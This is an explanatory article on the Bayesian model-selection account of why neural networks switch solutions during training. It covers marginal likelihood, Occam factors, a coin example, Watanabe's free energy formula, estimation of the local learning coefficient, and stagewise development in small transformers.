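# Loss and complexity as competing forces in neural network training: the Bayesian model-selection account

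## Loss, probability and the question of why networks change solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. A network often does its task one way for much of training, then switches to a different way over a fairly short period. One explanation, from Bayesian statistics, treats the different ways of doing the task as rival models of the data and compares how probable each one is given that data. A simple, rough model is more probable when there is little data, but a complex, accurate one becomes more probable as the amount of data grows.

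### Training, plateaus and changes of method

The loss measures how badly a network does on its data. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives log 2, about 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). Networks that predict quantities often use squared error, which equals the negative log probability up to scale and an additive constant if the noise is assumed to be Gaussian with fixed variance.

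Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing its slope with respect to every weight and moving all the weights slightly downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but adds some noise.

Although training takes small downhill steps, the loss often stays nearly flat for long stretches and then drops suddenly. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to read sixteen numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output was a copy of the first input. Between roughly steps 50 and 150 the loss hardly moved, and then it fell abruptly to near its best value. During the plateau the network already had a partial solution, since it copied the first number correctly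 but failed on the sums. Its attention, which determines which earlier positions each output draws on, had also begun to settle on the right pairs before the loss dropped. These experiments used small networks on artificial tasks, but Gopalani and Hu found two symptoms that accompany the plateau in those networks, repetitive output and internal representations that become nearly parallel, in the early training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

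Sometimes the earlier method is a complete and working one, and training replaces it anyway. Such changes run in both directions:

- **From a general rule to memorised cases.** Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters, and the networks first matched each image to labelled examples in the same input, then drifted towards labels stored in their weights, while the training loss went on falling.
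- **From memorised cases to a general rule.** Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that networks trained on small algorithmic datasets could start answering unseen cases correctly long after they had overfitted the training examples.

The word "memorised" slightly oversimplifies the character-labelling networks' final strategy. A follow-up by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that this strategy is a hybrid that still makes some use of the context.

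A solution here means a setting of the weights, together with its neighbourhood, that carries out the task in one particular way. Which solution a network reaches matters in practice because two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any they were trained on (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

Neither low loss nor simplicity alone explains why a network changes from a general rule to memorised cases. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that if the memorising solution has lower loss, this explains why it eventually takes over, but not why the general solution appears at all. A bias towards simplicity would account for the general solution's appearance but leave its later fading unexplained. They propose a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts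 as training goes on. Bayesian model comparison contains this kind of trade-off.

### How Bayesian comparison penalises flexible models

The **likelihood** of a parameter value w is the probability that the model with parameters w gives to the observed data. For n independent examples, it is a product of n probabilities and equals exp(−n × loss), where the loss is the average negative log probability per example. If two parameter values differ in loss by a fixed amount, the ratio of their likelihoods therefore grows exponentially with n.

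The **prior** is a probability distribution over w that describes which values are plausible before any data arrives. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling the result to total 1 gives the **posterior**, the distribution over w after taking the data into account. The rescaling constant is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | w) P(w) dw

This is the **marginal likelihood**, also known as the evidence. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the **Bayes factor**, and it converts prior odds into posterior odds:

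posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Averaging over the prior penalises flexibility. The standard account is David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). The probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets must add up to 1. A flexible model can fit many different data sets, so it has to spread its probability thinly, while a simple model concentrates its probability on a few. If the observed data is among those few, the simple model gives it a higher probability and the comparison favours it, even when the flexible model can be tuned to fit just as well. This effect, called the Bayesian Occam's razor, applies even when the two models start with equal odds.

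MacKay also gives an approximation that shows the size of the penalty. When the posterior has a single sharp peak,

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

For one parameter with a flat prior, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. This is the fraction of initially plausible values that remain plausible after seeing the data. A parameter that needs fine tuning has a small Occam factor, which penalizes the model heavily. In well-behaved models, the width of the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so, as Levine notes, each parameter adds a penalty of ½ log n.

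MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, gives an example in which the Occam factor alone separates two theories that fit the data perfectly. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with three suitably chosen fractions as coefficients. Suppose the first number and the number to be added could each have been any integer from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101² possible pairs produces the sequence, so its probability under the additive theory is about 0.0001. The cubic theory requires the right first number and the right three fractions, and with a comparable range for numerators and denominators, the probability is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds are therefore about forty million to one in favor of addition.

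### A fair coin against a coin of unknown bias

In the sequence example the complex theory has no advantage in fit, so more data of the same kind would never rescue it. A coin shows what happens when it does have one. de Benito and Wacker (2015), in *Bayesian model selection for linear regression*, set up the comparison with two models that start at even odds. The fair-coin model has no free parameter and gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to any particular sequence of n tosses. The unknown-bias model says that heads come up with some probability θ, with a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1. For a sequence with h heads, its marginal likelihood is

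∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ = h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!

and the Bayes factor for unknown bias over fair is this number times 2ⁿ.

If 60% of the tosses land heads, the model that gives the sequence a higher probability changes as n grows. At n = 10, with 6 heads, the probability is 1/1,024 under the fair-coin model and 1/2,310 under the unknown-bias model. The fair-coin model is favored by about 2.3 to 1, even though a bias of 0.6 fits the tosses better than a bias of 0.5. At n = 100 it is favored by only 1.1 to 1. At n = 1,000 the unknown-bias model is favored by a factor of about e¹⁷, or more than 20 million.

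Splitting the Bayes factor into its two parts shows where the reversal comes from.

| Tosses | Likelihood ratio, θ = 0.6 over fair | Occam factor | Bayes factor, unknown bias over fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 0.039 | 2.2 × 10⁷ |

On these tosses the fair coin has a loss of 0.693 per toss, and a coin with θ = 0.6 has a loss of 0.673. The loss gap is about 0.020, which looks negligible, but it enters once for every toss. The Occam factor shrinks only by about √10 each time the number of tosses goes up tenfold. In logarithms,

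log Bayes factor ≈ 0.020 n − ½ log n + 0.2

The gain from better fit is proportional to n and the penalty is proportional to log n, so the gain eventually exceeds the penalty. In this example, it does so after about 106 tosses.

The same sum is easier to understand toss by toss. After k heads in m tosses, the unknown-bias model predicts heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(m + 2). Its early estimates rest on very few tosses and can easily be worse than one half. Later they settle near 0.6 and beat one half on average. Having to learn the bias worsens predictions mostly on the early tosses, while the benefit of knowing it keeps accumulating.

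How soon the unknown-bias model overtakes the fair-coin model depends heavily on the loss gap between them. De Benito and Wacker simulated 1,000 tosses of a coin with a 55% chance of heads, and the fair-coin model stayed ahead until around toss 600. In *Very Short Introduction to Bayesian Model Comparison*, johnswentworth (2019) used an example with a much larger gap, 16 heads in 20 tosses, which already favours unknown bias by about 10 to 1. If heads and tails stay balanced, there is no gap, and the Bayes factor for unknown bias keeps falling, roughly as 1/√n.

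One reader of that post objected that the penalty comes from the choice of prior, since the comparison gives half the initial probability to a single value of θ. The objection is partly right. A uniform prior on θ between 0.25 and 0.75, for instance, is twice as dense near 0.6, so it roughly doubles the marginal likelihood of the unknown-bias model and brings the 60% crossover forward to between 50 and 60 tosses. Prior odds of 10 to 1 for the fair coin would delay it. But these choices only add a constant to the log odds, at least once n is large enough for the posterior to be narrow, and don't change how fast the two competing terms grow. The order in which the models are preferred is therefore much more robust to the prior than the number of tosses at which the preference changes.

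### From separate models to regions of one network

The coin example compares two models that a statistician specified in advance. A network in training is a single model with a single set of weights, and nobody has listed its possible solutions. Applying the same reasoning to the network requires comparing regions of its weight space.

MacKay comes close to this idea when he describes a complex model as a collection of submodels, only one of which survives the data. Formally the step is short. For a region U of weight space, with loss L(w) on the n examples and prior φ(w), Carroll and colleagues define the region's own marginal likelihood:

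Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw, over all w in U

The posterior probability of U is Z(U) divided by the same integral over the whole space. The ratio of Z values for regions around two different solutions is their posterior odds, because each integral already includes the region's share of the prior. As n grows, most of the posterior probability can shift from a broad region of higher-loss weights to a narrow region of lower-loss weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes this as the usual statistical model selection happening implicitly inside one model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the regions where the posterior concentrates "internal models".

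Complexity is harder to measure for neural networks than for coins. The fair coin has no free parameters and the other coin has one, but solutions in two regions of a network's weight space have the same number of weights, so counting parameters is not enough to compare their complexity. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics on which this account draws, replaces the count with the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases.

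The other difficulty is applying the Bayesian account to training. The posterior changes with n, the number of examples. A run of SGD on a fixed dataset keeps n constant while the number of steps t increases, and it follows one path through weight space instead of spreading probability over all of it. The coin calculation gives no reason to expect this path to visit solutions in the order in which they would come to dominate the posterior as n grows. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some principle, as yet unknown, makes training resemble the Bayesian trade-off, and Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry behind the Bayesian results also predicts what gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) similarly states that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its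 connection to the stages seen under SGD is a conjecture.

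## How complexity is defined and measured in a neural network

If each parameter adds ½ log n to the penalty, as in the coin example, a model with d parameters has a penalty of (d/2) log n. This is generally too high for neural networks, because many of their weights can change without affecting what the network does. The learning coefficient, λ, replaces d/2 and can differ between solutions of the same network.

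### The penalty for a single bowl-shaped optimum

It is easier to work with the **free energy** of a region U of weight space than with its marginal likelihood Z(U):

F(U) = −log Z(U)

Products turn into sums, so fit and penalty appear as separate terms. A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior.

Suppose the region contains one best setting w₀, and let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the loss at w₀, averaged over the whole distribution that the examples come from. Up to random fluctuations that affect only a constant,

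Z(U) ≈ exp(−n L(w₀)) × ∫ exp(−n K(w)) φ(w) dw

The factor exp(−n K(w)) is near 1 where K is well below 1/n and near 0 where K is well above it, so the integral roughly measures the prior volume of the weights with K below 1/n. If the loss surface around w₀ is a bowl, K grows as the square of the distance from w₀, and those weights fill a ball of radius about 1/√n. In d dimensions the volume of that ball is proportional to n to the power −d/2. Taking minus the logarithm gives the penalty:

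F(U) ≈ n L(w₀) + (d/2) log n + constant

With a million examples, each parameter adds about 6.9 to the free energy. The steepness of the bowl affects only the constant term. The **Laplace approximation** keeps that part of the constant by adding ½ log det H, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

This derivation requires a regular model. A model is regular if different parameter values give different predictions, so that there is only one best setting, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around that setting.

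### Why the bowl is the wrong picture for a network

Networks break both conditions. Levine gives a simple case in which one column of a weight matrix is zero. The network then ignores one output of the previous layer, so the weights that produce that output can take any values. Another case involves the ReLU, a common unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights and biases that feed a layer of ReLUs by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's outputs. The best settings therefore form curves and surfaces along which the loss is constant.

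On such a surface the Hessian has at least one direction of zero curvature, so its determinant is zero, the log determinant is minus infinity, and the Laplace approximation breaks down. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) discusses two earlier responses to this problem. Zhang and colleagues (2018) used the approximation to explain a preference for wide minima as a competition between energy (loss) and entropy (volume), but acknowledged that minima with singular Hessians need a finer measure. Smith and Le (2018) argued that the degeneracy was not a major problem.

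Lau and colleagues accept the second view only for the mildest kind of degeneracy, where some directions are completely flat and all the others are quadratic. In that case, one can drop the flat directions and count the rest. But a direction can have zero curvature without being flat. The function w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0 and still rises on both sides. The Hessian shows zero curvature both in that direction and in one the network does not use, although the two contribute differently to the volume of good weights.

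### Defining λ by volume

The way out is to measure the volume directly. Take a solution w* that is a local minimum of the average loss over the data distribution, and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Sumio Watanabe, the statistician who developed singular learning theory, showed that as ε goes to zero this volume always takes the form

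V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

provided the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The exponent λ is the **local learning coefficient** of the solution, and m, a whole number of at least 1, is its **multiplicity**. When m = 1, halving the tolerated excess loss divides the volume by 2^λ. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that near-optimal weights stay plentiful even under a strict tolerance.

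The first of Levine's two cases is the loss w² for a single weight w between −1 and 1. The condition w² ≤ ε holds on an interval of length 2√ε, so m = 1 and λ = ½, which matches d/2.

The second is the loss a²b² on the square where both weights run from −1 to 1. Up to scale, this is the loss of a very small network that computes y = b·a·x when the right answer is always zero. Either weight can be anything if the other is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The condition a²b² ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ √ε. For |a| below √ε, b can take any value, which gives an area of 4√ε. For larger |a|, b has to stay within a range of length 2√ε/|a|, and integrating over a gives 2√ε log(1/ε). The total is

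V(ε) = 2√ε log(1/ε) + 4√ε

so λ = ½ and m = 2. There are two weights, but λ is the same as for one. At ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal region covers about 5.6% of the square. For an ordinary bowl, a² + b², it would cover about 0.008%.

The logarithm comes from the crossing point. Halfway along one arm of the cross, at a = ½ and b = 0, the loss is locally quadratic in b and the multiplicity is 1.

| Loss near the origin, two weights | Directions with zero curvature | λ | m |
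|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | none | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | one | ½ | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | both | ½ | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | both | ½ | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | both | ¼ | 1 |

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their contributions to λ add up. A quadratic direction contributes ½, a quartic one ¼ and a flat one nothing. The last three rows of the table all have a zero Hessian at the origin, but they do not all have the same λ. Conversely, replacing w₁² + w₂² by 100w₁² + w₂² changes the Hessian but not λ. λ measures how the volume scales with the tolerance, which is different from the width of the basin, although low-complexity solutions are commonly described as lying in "broad basins".

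Lau and colleagues also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches volumes near w* by a factor between two positive constants, which affects c but not the exponent. The ReLU rescaling above is one such change. Hessian-based measures of flatness can give very different values for the two rescaled copies of a network, even though both compute the same function.

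### Watanabe's free energy formula

The step from volume to free energy is the same as in the regular case. The factor exp(−n K(w)) keeps roughly the weights with excess loss below 1/n, so the integral is close to V(1/n), or c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for a region U around the solution w*:

F(U) = n L(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

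The first term measures fit and grows in proportion to n. The second, λ log n, is the complexity penalty, where λ equals d/2 in a regular model and is at most d/2, often less, in a singular one. The third term is a small reduction for multiplicity and grows extremely slowly. For a million examples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6. The remainder includes the prior's density near w*, the constant c and random variation in the sample. For a solution with λ = 100, the penalty at a million examples is about 1,380. Reducing the loss by 0.0014 per example would offset it.

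The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The n examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The weight space is closed and bounded, the log probabilities are analytic in the weights, and the prior is positive near w*.
- No other weights in the region have lower average loss than w*, and none with equal loss have a smaller λ.
- All the best weights in the region make the same predictions.
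- Near them, the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between the best predictions and those at w is at most a constant times its mean. Watanabe calls this "relatively finite variance".

The last two conditions hold if some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, as in synthetic tasks where another network of the same design generates the labels. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data. Text raises a further difficulty because successive words are not independent. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* treats each context window as a single example, which makes the formula usable for a language model's training loss but leaves out most of what people want from such a model.

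The same λ controls how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. If the model can represent the true distribution, the expected gap between that distribution and the learner's posterior-averaged predictions is λ/n to leading order. The result does not cover the single set of weights that SGD returns.

### λ as description length and as a trace of program structure

The volume law can also be expressed in bits. Specifying a small region takes more bits than specifying a large one, and Lau and colleagues point out that halving an already small tolerance takes λ additional bits. A solution with low λ therefore needs less precise weights.

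*Compressibility Measures Complexity* turns this into a theorem about sending data. A sender and a receiver both know the network's architecture. The sender transmits a setting of the weights in one message and the examples in a second, where examples to which the network assigns high probability get short codes. Predictions produced by a large volume of weight space also get short codes in the first message, because any setting in that volume would do. A tighter tolerance ε on the weights lengthens the first message, and a looser one lengthens the second. The best compromise is an ε proportional to 1/n, because n examples are too few to justify finer distinctions between weights. The total length then exceeds that of the shortest possible code, which is based on the true distribution, by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded amount. This excess is the penalty from the free energy formula.

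A rougher argument in the same work connects λ to quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. If rounding may raise the loss by at most ε, each of the d weights needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. The experiments used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. For each saved model, the researchers found the smallest number of allowed values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ, with R² of at least 0.98.

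This is good evidence that the two quantities rise together, but weaker evidence for the formula. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the linear fits. Both quantities also rise with training time, and plots against the training step look much like plots against λ. The sizes do not match either. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, so for models with millions or billions of weights, the formula would give only a tiny fraction of one bit per weight. Results for other ways of shrinking or disturbing a model were more mixed. When the researchers approximated weight matrices by products of smaller ones, resistance to compression mostly rose with the estimated λ but levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise of a fixed size to all weights gave no simple relation.

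Another line of work relates λ to the structure of programs. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) represents the programs that solve a task as singular points of an analytic function, and shows that a program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description, bounds the λ of its point. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) develops a structure-preserving map from programs to singularities, so that the way a program is put together shows up in the geometry around the corresponding point. If something similar held for trained networks, λ would carry information about the algorithm inside them as well as about its precision. (Program length can also serve directly as a prior over solutions, which a later section takes up.)

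In general, though, λ depends on the architecture as well as the task. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that blends two functions:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a table of random entries. If f₁ is the right answer, the solution is w = 1, the squared error grows quadratically as w moves away, and λ = ½. If f₂ is right, the solution is w = 0. Near this solution w⁸ stays close to zero, so the error grows only as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. By this measure the random table is simpler than the identity function. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network define an algorithm rather than just mixing two existing ones. But they accept the underlying objection, which they credit to Skalse (2023), that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks favour functions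 that people find simple. The explanation would also require showing that such functions have low λ in ordinary architectures.

### Estimating λ from nearby weights

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few families of models. For anything else, researchers estimate it by sampling.

Rearranging the free energy formula gives λ ≈ (F(U) − n L(w*)) / log n, but F(U) is an integral over millions of dimensions. Watanabe found a substitute. He used the **tempered posterior**, which multiplies the log-likelihood by a factor β:

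p(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβ L(w))

At β = 1 this distribution is the ordinary posterior, and at β = 0 it is the prior. In physics terms, β is an inverse temperature, and lowering it lets the samples spread to weights with higher loss. At β = 1/log n, the average of n L(w) over this distribution matches the free energy to leading order, so it can be used to estimate the free energy without computing the whole integral.

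The volume law shows why an average loss contains λ at all. If the volume below excess loss ε grows as ε^λ, the density of weights at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβε), and the mean of the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of sampled nearby weights − loss at the solution)

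The hat in λ̂ marks an estimate. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 would give λ̂ ≈ 72.

To estimate the local coefficient, the samples have to stay near the solution. Lau and colleagues replace the prior with a spring-like term of strength γ that pulls the samples back to w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

They draw from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is close to SGD with added noise. The procedure is:

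1. Start at the solution, w = w*, and choose β, γ and a step size η.
2. Draw a random batch of examples. Compute its loss at w, and the gradient g of that loss.
3. Record the batch loss.
4. Move the weights by −(η/2) × [nβ g + γ(w − w*)] and add Gaussian noise of variance η to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the recorded losses stop rising. Discard the losses up to that point and average those that follow.
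6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

In practice, researchers run several chains of noisy gradient steps and average the results. The gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, the noise pushes them away from the minimum, and the average loss at which the two balance depends on how much low-loss volume is nearby. This takes roughly as much compute as the same number of SGD steps.

The theory covers sampling from a small ball with a hard edge, but the estimator replaces that ball with a spring-like penalty of strength γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that both give the same λ for suitable values of γ.

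### Checks against known values

The best test uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's loss surface is highly degenerate. In 2024, Aoyagi published a formula that gives the network's learning coefficient, λ, exactly. Lau and colleagues evaluated the formula for many random networks and found that λ falls as the number of layers grows, even though the parameter count rises.

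They then compared λ̂ with the exact values for randomly built networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The largest class had up to 40 layers and up to 3,000 units per layer. Each matrix had an even chance of being replaced with one of lower rank, so that the true functions varied in complexity. The estimates were close to the exact values across this range, whether the sampler started from the true weights or from weights that SGD had found. Some runs failed because the sampling chains diverged. The largest class has 54 results, compared with 93 to 100 in each of the others, because of both the computing budget and these failures.

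*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports two more tests. In a small ReLU network, sampling with random batches gave almost the same estimates as a slower standard method that uses the full dataset at every step, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Rescaling adjacent ReLU layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude left λ̂ unchanged, as the theory requires, but only when the step size for each group of weights was adjusted by hand to match the rescaling.

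None of this shows that estimates of λ are accurate for large nonlinear networks. Agreement between two samplers shows that the one that needs less compute is an adequate replacement for the other, but confirming that either is right requires a known λ. Furman and Lau write that the question can't be answered until mathematicians derive exact values for such networks.

### Where the estimates go wrong

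Negative estimates are the most obvious failure, since λ is always positive. They appear when the chain drifts to weights with lower loss than the starting point, often because the starting point was not a minimum. A smaller step size, a shorter chain or a stronger spring makes this less likely. However, small steps and short chains may leave the neighbourhood unexplored and give an estimate that is too low, and with a very strong spring, the samples reflect the spring more than the loss surface. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors, which inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge. Lau and colleagues found that step size was the most important setting and had to tune it separately for each network size.

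The inverse temperature β is harder to choose. In principle, the factor nβ in the estimate λ̂ cancels the effect of β on the sampling, but in practice λ̂ changes with β. The theoretical choice, β = 1/log n, is also impractical for large datasets because the gradient term overwhelms the noise unless the steps are very small. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces n with the batch size. With batches of 100 examples, nβ is about 22, whereas the theoretical choice for a million examples gives about 72,000.

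The Pythia estimates used nβ = 30, so a λ̂ of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained model. The theory defines λ in the limit where this excess loss goes to zero, which is very far from 3.3. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* itself describes values in the hundreds as unrealistic for models with up to billions of parameters, and warns that the estimates may be systematically biased. The researchers therefore kept the settings fixed across training and compared only checkpoints of the same model, hypothesizing that the distortion affects all of them alike.

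Comparisons under fixed settings can still be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum of SGD one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower λ̂ and better accuracy on unseen images. In most of these runs the training loss had fallen to about zero, so the loss alone could not have distinguished them.

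### How λ̂ changes while small transformers train

Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator to two small transformers throughout training. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and did in-context linear regression. In this task, each input sequence contains pairs of numbers x and y related by a hidden linear rule that differs between sequences, and the network has to predict the next y from the pairs so far.

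The researchers smoothed each λ̂ curve and used its plateaus, where λ̂ briefly stopped changing, to divide training into stages. Only then did they look for changes in behaviour and internal structure. Each run had five stages, and the table lists the first four.

| Model | Training steps | λ̂ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | rises | Predicts each word piece from the one before it |
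| Language | 900–6,500 | rises | Uses position and predicts common longer sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | falls | Some attention heads specialise in the previous word piece |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | rises | Other heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word piece and draw on what followed it |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | rises | Makes the best prediction that ignores the context |
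| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | rises | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | falls | Same trend, with many weights collapsing to zero |

The researchers found no notable change in the fifth stage of any run. The first four language stages appeared in all five training runs with different random starting weights, though the last part of training varied. The regression curves hardly differed between runs. The exact stage boundaries depend on choices such as the amount of smoothing and the checkpoint spacing.

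For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, but these measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries. Curvature and λ̂ sometimes moved in opposite directions. From about step 20,000, for example, curvature fell while λ̂ was still rising.

λ is defined at a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one, so these curves stretch the definition. Levine notes that at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions, the volume of weights within ε of the current loss does not shrink to zero as ε does, so there is no exponent to measure. With a strong enough spring, the estimator still returns stable numbers, but Hoogland and colleagues leave open what those numbers measure. The match between stages and behaviour is a correlation in two small models. It shows that λ̂ is sensitive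 to changes in how a model does its task, but not that degeneracy causes those changes.

The rising stages fit the pattern of a simple, inaccurate solution being replaced by a complex, accurate one, but the falling stages do not. In the regression model, many weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, went to zero during the two falling stages. The output then stopped depending on many other weights, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the drop in λ̂. For the language model, they suggest only that interaction between attention heads may be involved.

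A lower λ at equal loss reduces the free energy, so the formula allows such a change but does not explain its timing. In the stages where λ̂ fell, the loss fell too, because the regression model kept improving on typical sequences. A solution with both lower loss and lower λ has the lower free energy at every large sample size, so the Bayesian account gives no reason for the network to stay at a worse one for tens of thousands of steps first. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

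## Posterior odds: which solution wins at a given sample size

Comparing the free energies of different regions of weight space shows which solution holds most of the posterior at a given sample size. The method goes back to section 7.6 of Sumio Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calls it **internal model selection** because the candidates are regions of one network's weight space, not separate models.

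### How the posterior divides between regions

Suppose that K regions together cover the weight space. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, splits the prior into K smooth pieces, one for each region. Each piece is zero outside its own region, and at every point the pieces add up to the original prior, so neighbouring regions can overlap at their edges without double counting. The network's marginal likelihood is then the sum of the regions' marginal likelihoods, and region k holds this share of the posterior:

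P(region k) = exp(−F_k) / [exp(−F₁) + … + exp(−F_K)]

Free energies are measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A difference of 1 nat between two regions means posterior odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the one with lower free energy, and a difference of 10 nats means odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the best region's free energy is at least g nats below that of every other region, the other K − 1 regions together have at most (K − 1) exp(−g) times its posterior probability. For a thousand regions and a difference of 20 nats, that is about two millionths.

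The free energy F of the whole network also stays close to the lowest of the regional values:

min F_k − log K ≤ F ≤ min F_k

With a thousand regions, log K is only 6.9. As n grows, F follows whichever region's curve is lowest, switching where another curve crosses below it.

Near such a crossing, two regions may together contain almost all the posterior probability. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats this case as a mixture. The posterior average of any quantity, such as the network's prediction for a particular input, is the sum of its averages over the two regions, each weighted by that region's share of the probability. When the shares swap, the prediction moves from one solution's answer to the other's.

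### The log-odds and the crossover

Let U be the region around a simple, less accurate solution and V the region around a complex, more accurate one. The posterior log-odds of complex over simple are log Z(V) − log Z(U), which equals F(U) − F(V). Substituting the free energy formula for each region and collecting terms gives

log-odds = n Δℓ − Δλ log n + lower-order terms

The first term is the complex solution's advantage in fit, and the second is its extra complexity penalty. Carroll and colleagues derive the same expression with the simple solution in the numerator, which reverses the signs. If the lower-order terms cancel, the log-odds are zero when

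n / log n = Δλ / Δℓ

The left-hand side rises steadily once n exceeds e, about 2.7, so beyond the first few examples there is at most one crossover. (The equation can have a second root just above n = 1, but a large-sample formula has no meaning there.)

As with the coin, the loss term eventually exceeds the complexity penalty, however small the loss gap, because n / log n grows without limit. With Δλ = 20, each doubling of the sample size doubles the loss term but adds only 13.9 nats to the penalty.

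### A worked example

For a loss gap of Δℓ = 0.02 and a complexity gap of Δλ = 20, the crossover condition without lower-order terms is n / log n = 1,000, which gives n ≈ 9,118.

| n | Gain in fit, n Δℓ | Extra penalty, Δλ log n | Log-odds, complex over simple | Complex solution's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 138.2 | −118.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵² |
| 9,000 | 180.0 | 182.1 | −2.1 | 11% |
| 9,118 | 182.4 | 182.4 | 0 | 50% |
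| 9,300 | 186.0 | 182.8 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 20,000 | 400.0 | 198.1 | 201.9 | almost 100% |

Near the crossover, each further example adds about 0.018 nats to the log-odds in favor of the complex solution. The odds go from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 for the complex one between about 8,860 and 9,380 examples, a range of under 6% of the crossover sample size. Watanabe points out that such sharp changes make it hard to diagnose whether a learning process is working properly.

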